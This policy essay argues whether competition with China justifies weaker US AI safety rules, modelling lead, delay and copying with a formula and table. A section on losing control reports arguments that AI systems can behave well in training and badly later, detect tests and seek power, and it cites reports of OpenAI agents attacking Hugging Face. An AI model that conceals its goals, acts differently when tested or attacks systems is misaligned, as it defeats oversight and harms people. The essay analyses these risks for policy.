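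Amodei's commercial interest in a slowdown is less clear than his interest in chip controls. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A company in that position could benefit if everyone slowed down together. But chip controls mainly restrict Nvidia and Chinese developers, while Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company restricts Anthropic. Amodei also proposed principles for legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement, in a follow-up essay that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such laws would apply to Anthropic as well as its American rivals.

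## Does competition with China justify weaker safety rules?

In May 2023 Sam Altman warned the Senate that regulating AI could slow American industry, to the benefit of China or someone else. Ding, Xiao and Toner opened *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* with that warning and spent the essay answering it. Written out in full, the argument for weaker rules has four premises:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
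2. Safety rules would slow American developers by enough to matter.
3. China would not slow down too.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

The argument holds only if all four are true. For example, if China were ten years behind, a delay would still leave America well ahead, and if a rule caused no delay, it wouldn't matter how close China was.

Research on China can show how close Chinese developers are to American ones and provide considerable evidence about whether they would slow down. It doesn't establish how long a rule would delay an American company, which depends on the rule's text and how the company works. On the last premise, China specialists can describe what Beijing might do with a lead, but they have no special knowledge of how likely American AI is to cause a disaster or how to weigh one danger against the other.

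### Is China close enough for a delay to matter?

Ding, Xiao and Toner thought America could regulate AI without losing its lead, partly because they believed China was two or three years behind. A three-month delay would use up about a tenth of a lead that long, but more than 40% of the actual lead, which has averaged about seven months. By overestimating the lead, they made regulation look much less damaging to it than it was.

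Their conclusion could still be right, because they also thought Chinese developers depended heavily on American research. If so, a rule that delayed American work would also delay some of the Chinese work that builds on it.

America also leads in computing power. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. Mandatory testing wouldn't reduce the number of chips American companies have, so they would keep this advantage even if a Chinese model caught up while an American one was under review.

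### Would safety rules slow American developers?

Safety rules differ greatly in how much they slow AI development. A duty to report accidents takes up staff time but doesn't have to delay a model's release. A compulsory review before release does delay it, and a pause in training delays everything that follows. The executive order of June 2026 asked for a voluntary review of up to 30 days, so it seems unlikely to have erased an American lead of several months.

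Abiri has collected the most evidence that rules need not cause much delay. He calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice", and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". Most of his evidence comes from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to approval by 40%.
- The median time that the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process, beginning in 1992.
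- An analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

The first two examples compare a fast regulator with a slow one, but the companies object to having a regulator at all. Even the faster drug review takes longer than America's entire lead over China in AI, so the companies would have good reason to complain if legislators copied it. Abiri concedes that bad rules do real damage. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

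His evidence shows that the design of a rule matters a great deal, but not that an AI safety rule would have no downside. The companies' case is no stronger, since in the passages Abiri quotes, neither OpenAI nor Google estimates the delay in months.

### Would China slow down too?

China has had its own binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". According to Abiri, regulators held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months while they assessed it. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

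Alvin Graylin, who has worked in the technology industry in both countries for 35 years, gave a higher and more recent figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He said that China's internet regulator had checked 700 or 800 models before release. He also described rules against addictive content and virtual girlfriends, said that Chinese AI companies are liable for harm they cause, and called the idea that China won't slow down "complete BS".

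China does regulate AI, as Graylin says, but that doesn't mean it would slow down alongside America. Many of its rules concern what a chatbot may say. The 2023 measures apply only to products for the public, so a developer can train a more powerful model before it has to satisfy them. Before they took effect, Beijing also dropped a plan to license every service in advance. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

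Using China's rules to show that America can regulate safely has another problem. Researchers measured China's lag of about seven months while those rules were in force, so it already includes any delay they cause. A new American rule would shorten America's lead unless China also added a new rule.

The Chinese rules are better evidence of how much regulation delays developers. Graylin says they haven't slowed Chinese developers much, and Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks once the paperwork was standard. If so, a country can check every public model before release and still stay close to the frontier. But checking a chatbot's political answers may take less time than checking whether it can help someone build a weapon.

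China might also slow down under an agreement with the United States. On 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had already agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Exchanging test methods would make it easier for both to adopt similar tests, but neither government has promised to delay anything or offered to match a delay by the other. For now it is reasonable to assume that China wouldn't match an American delay.

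### A worked example

A simple formula shows how a delay would affect the lead. The numbers here are illustrative. Let *L* be America's lead in months, *d* the number of months by which a rule delays American developers, and *f* the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying American work. While the Americans are held up, Chinese developers make only the progress that doesn't depend on copying, so they gain *d*(1 − *f*) months. The new lead is

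*L* − *d*(1 − *f*).

If America leads China by seven months, safety rules delay American developers by three months, and half of Chinese progress depends on copying American work, then Chinese developers gain 1.5 months and America keeps a lead of 5.5 months.

| Case | *L* | *d* | *f* | New lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| One-month review | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
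| No copying | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Two-month lead | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-month lead, no copying | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Year-long delay | 7 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Year-long delay, no copying | 7 | 12 | 0 | −5 |

A negative number means China has taken the lead. The lead disappears when *d* = *L*/(1 − *f*), which is 14 months in the starting case and seven without copying. A review of one to three months would therefore preserve the lead unless it is very small, but a year's delay would do so only if copying matters a great deal.

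A rule that permanently slows American developers, unlike one that delays them once, puts them further and further behind schedule. If the rule cuts their pace by 10%, they are 1.2 months behind after a year and 2.4 months behind after two. With the other numbers as in the starting case, their lead would last 140 months, or only 56 months if the rule cut their pace by 25%. Legislators should worry more about rules that slow all research than about a single check before release.

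The hardest number to estimate is *f*. Writing in Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson give several reasons to think it is high. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. Graylin thinks people exaggerate the copying. He points out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that most laboratories distill each other's models.

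The formula also overstates how much copying would help America in the early months of an American delay, because Chinese developers could keep copying work that is already available. A cautious legislator should therefore set *f* to zero for a short delay, which leaves a lead of four months in the starting case.

If a safety rule delays a model's release but not its development, Chinese developers can't train on the model's outputs until it is released. Such a rule could slow them more than it slows American developers.

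Some hawks' claims about copying undercut their case against rules. A Washington Examiner writer says that China closed the gap "often using highly suspicious means". If China caught up mainly by copying or theft, *f* is high and America would lose less of its lead by delaying. America would lose more if China caught up mainly through its own work, but then theft explains little of China's progress.

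A hawk could object that America needs a lead of at least, say, six months to be safe. The delay in the starting case would then be too long, and only a delay of two months or less would be acceptable. But the hawk would have to explain why six months is enough and 5.5 isn't. And if America's real lead is five months, it already falls short without any new rule.

### How bad would it be to lose the lead?

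A lead of a few months matters much more if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Suppose two countries follow the same path five months apart. If AI capability doubles every two years, the leader's models are about 16% more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 32 times as capable. Capability is hard to put on a single scale, but the example shows why people who expect rapid self-improvement think there is no room for delay.

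Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead. They expect shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to slow the process, and they think a competitor would catch up once its own AI began to improve itself. They wrote this in May 2026, before Amodei said that AI had begun to speed up its own development. They may still be right about the shortages, but a rival that catches up a few months later could be too late if the leader has already used its advantage.

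Some technological leads last for decades, such as those of a few companies in the most advanced chipmaking machines and of the United States in stealth aircraft. These leads depend on factories, large investments and practical skill that is hard to copy, while knowledge about AI spreads through papers and staff who change jobs. This suggests that America's lead in chips will outlast its lead in models. A rule about testing models has little effect on the lead in chips.

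Part of Abiri's evidence that American leads in AI disappear quickly is weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. But by then the best models were scoring near the maximum, so any two of them would look alike on the test. On Epoch's index, the gap widened during 2025. His argument also wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

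A delay of a few months probably wouldn't be decisive for most military uses. Graylin notes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work, and cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If so, the Pentagon could gain more time by speeding up its approvals than it would lose to a three-month safety review. Cyberattacks may be an exception, since a government could use a new model for them as soon as it had one.

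Williams (2025) makes the hawkish case more broadly, writing that the stakes of the competition "will not permit either nation to relent". He also says the competition will last for decades. A single three-month delay is less likely to determine the outcome of a contest that long, unless a small lead becomes decisive at some point.

### Losing control of AI

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, carries three risks. America could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They think the third could be far worse than the other two.

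Rendall and colleagues argue that developers reward an AI system for doing what they want but can't easily tell why it does it. A system with the wrong goal can behave well in training and badly later, and recent models can often detect tests. A race leaves less time to find such faults and gives an advantage to developers who don't look for them. As evidence that the problem has begun, Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

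The survey measured what researchers expected, and they could be wrong. An AI that seeks power also might never get much of it. The argument has little bearing on ordinary rules, since fear of superintelligence is no reason to pass a privacy law. But it matters for rules on the most powerful models, because America would not have won anything if an American company were first to build an AI that nobody can control.

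A legislator deciding on a safety rule needs to know how much it would change each risk. Marc Andreessen's claim that a Chinese victory is the greatest risk of AI is therefore not enough to justify weaker rules, even if it is true. Suppose that a rule raises the chance of China taking a decisive lead by one percentage point and lowers the chance of losing control of AI by two. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support the rule, but someone who thinks a Chinese lead is three times as bad should oppose it. Nobody has reliable numbers for these changes, and research on China could help estimate only the change in the chance of a Chinese lead.

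Officials could easily get this comparison wrong under pressure. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Eric Schmidt and two co-authors compare an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. The warning carries some weight because Schmidt himself did much to spread the idea that America might lose to China.

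A better objection to American safety rules is that they don't bind Chinese developers, so they may achieve little if one reckless developer anywhere can cause a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues accept that one could. But as long as America leads, its companies will probably be the first to build a dangerous system, and American rules would apply to them. Safety methods can also spread to other countries. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want an accident there either.

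Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed racing first and using part of the lead to work on safety later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would do this, since it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. A government with no right to test the companies' models would also struggle to know when to slow down for safety, and it would need a rule to make the companies do so. Aschenbrenner's plan is therefore a poor argument for getting rid of safety rules, even though it is an argument for moving fast now.

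One can also accept that rules will slow America down and still support them. *Regulate or Compete?*, an online essay on American AI policy, concludes that the lead over China and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify guardrails, "even if it stifles innovation". The conclusion depends partly on the size of the lead, so it is less secure now that the lead is a matter of months. But the essay at least compares the harm a delay would do with the harm it would prevent, which most of the slogans about China leave out.

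### When the China threat supports stricter rules

The more dangerous China is, the more important it is to stop its spies from stealing American models. Arbel and Tokson point out that these models are stored in networked private data centres, which makes them easier targets than nuclear secrets in government buildings. They think security at American companies is often too weak to keep out skilled state hackers, and that pressure to move fast weakens it further. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from the company's internal systems.

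In the worked example, a three-month delay reduces a seven-month lead to 5.5 months, or to four if there is no copying. Stealing the best American model could reduce the lead to almost nothing in a day. A hawk who wants to protect the lead should therefore support a rule that makes companies guard their models, even if complying takes three months. Few companies can afford to do this if their competitors don't, which is a good reason to make it compulsory.

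Testing can also serve national defence. Rendall and colleagues note that an adversary can manipulate today's most advanced AI systems with carefully designed inputs. An army that uses AI to choose targets needs to know whether an enemy could trick the system, and it needs to test more when the enemy is more capable. A weapon that the enemy can redirect is worse than one that arrives three months late, which Pete Hegseth overlooks when he argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

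Competition with China could justify weakening some safety rules but not others. For instance, a rule requiring developers to publish the full details of their models might help outside researchers find faults, but it would also help Chinese developers copy the models. Someone who takes the threat seriously could want that rule weakened and security rules made stricter.

A small threat doesn't justify a rule either. If Chinese developers were ten years behind, it would still be pointless to make American companies file long reports that nobody reads. Supporters of regulation sometimes play down China as if that proved their case, but it only removes one objection. They still have to say what harm a rule would prevent and show that the rule would work. Arbel and Tokson ask for the same cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to prescription drugs, coal-fired power plants and cars.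 An American lead can count as one of the benefits, but how much it counts depends on the rule.
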